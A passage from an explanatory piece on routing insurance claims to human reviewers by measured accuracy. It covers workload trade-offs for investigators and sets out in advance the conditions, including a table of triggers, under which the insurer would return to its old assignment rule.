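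Reviewers may object because the new mix of work is worse for them. Baron and colleagues surveyed investigators in Michigan, who disagreed widely about how burdensome high-risk cases were compared with low-risk ones. In the simulation, a rule that considered only performance and kept each investigator's number of cases the same left 27% of them at least 10% worse off.

The rule that achieved the 14% reduction lets investigators keep their usual mix or trade one kind of case for the other. The exchange rate depends on how well each person handles each kind, and each new case goes to whoever is furthest below their agreed share. In the simulation, nobody was worse off than under the rotation, and 26% were at least 10% better off. An insurer could likewise offer Grace three fewer ordinary claims for every two suspected forgeries she takes. The insurer should also meet any employment rules on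 scoring staff, and let reviewers see their own records and dispute the answers that counted against them.

### When to withdraw the rule

The insurer should decide before the launch what would make it return to the old rule, because people who have spent months building the new one will find reasons to keep it. To check whether the new rule is still better, the insurer can continue the paired comparison on a small scale. Each month, it also sends 100 random claims to the person the old rule would have chosen, and a panel settles the disagreements. This takes about ten extra hours of review and 45 hours of the panel's time. After a year, the insurer would know the difference in accuracy to within about three percentage points.

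It could set these limits:

| Problem | Return to the old rule if |
|---|---|
| No gain in accuracy | The new rule is not ahead after 12 months, or is clearly behind at an earlier check |
| Stale scores | A second set of 100 seeded claims after an update also yields 78 or fewer right answers |
| Gaming | New seeded claims still fail to predict the panel's results |
| Overload | The average wait exceeds the agreed limit for two months despite lower caps |
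| Resistance | Supervisors change more than a third of assignments for three months |

If measured routing works for water damage but not for forgeries, the insurer can withdraw it for forgeries alone and go back to the old rule there. If the old rule sent everything to the head of claims and did worse than random assignment in the trial, a better fallback is to assign each case to whichever competent reviewer is available.

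If the team is not accurate enough under either routing rule to meet the insurer's overall reliability target, going back to the old rule would not help. The insurer instead has to train its reviewers, change what they see or adjust what the AI escalates.

Someone who did not build the rule should have the authority to switch it off the same day. The old rule therefore has to stay in the software, with a current list of the people it would send claims to.
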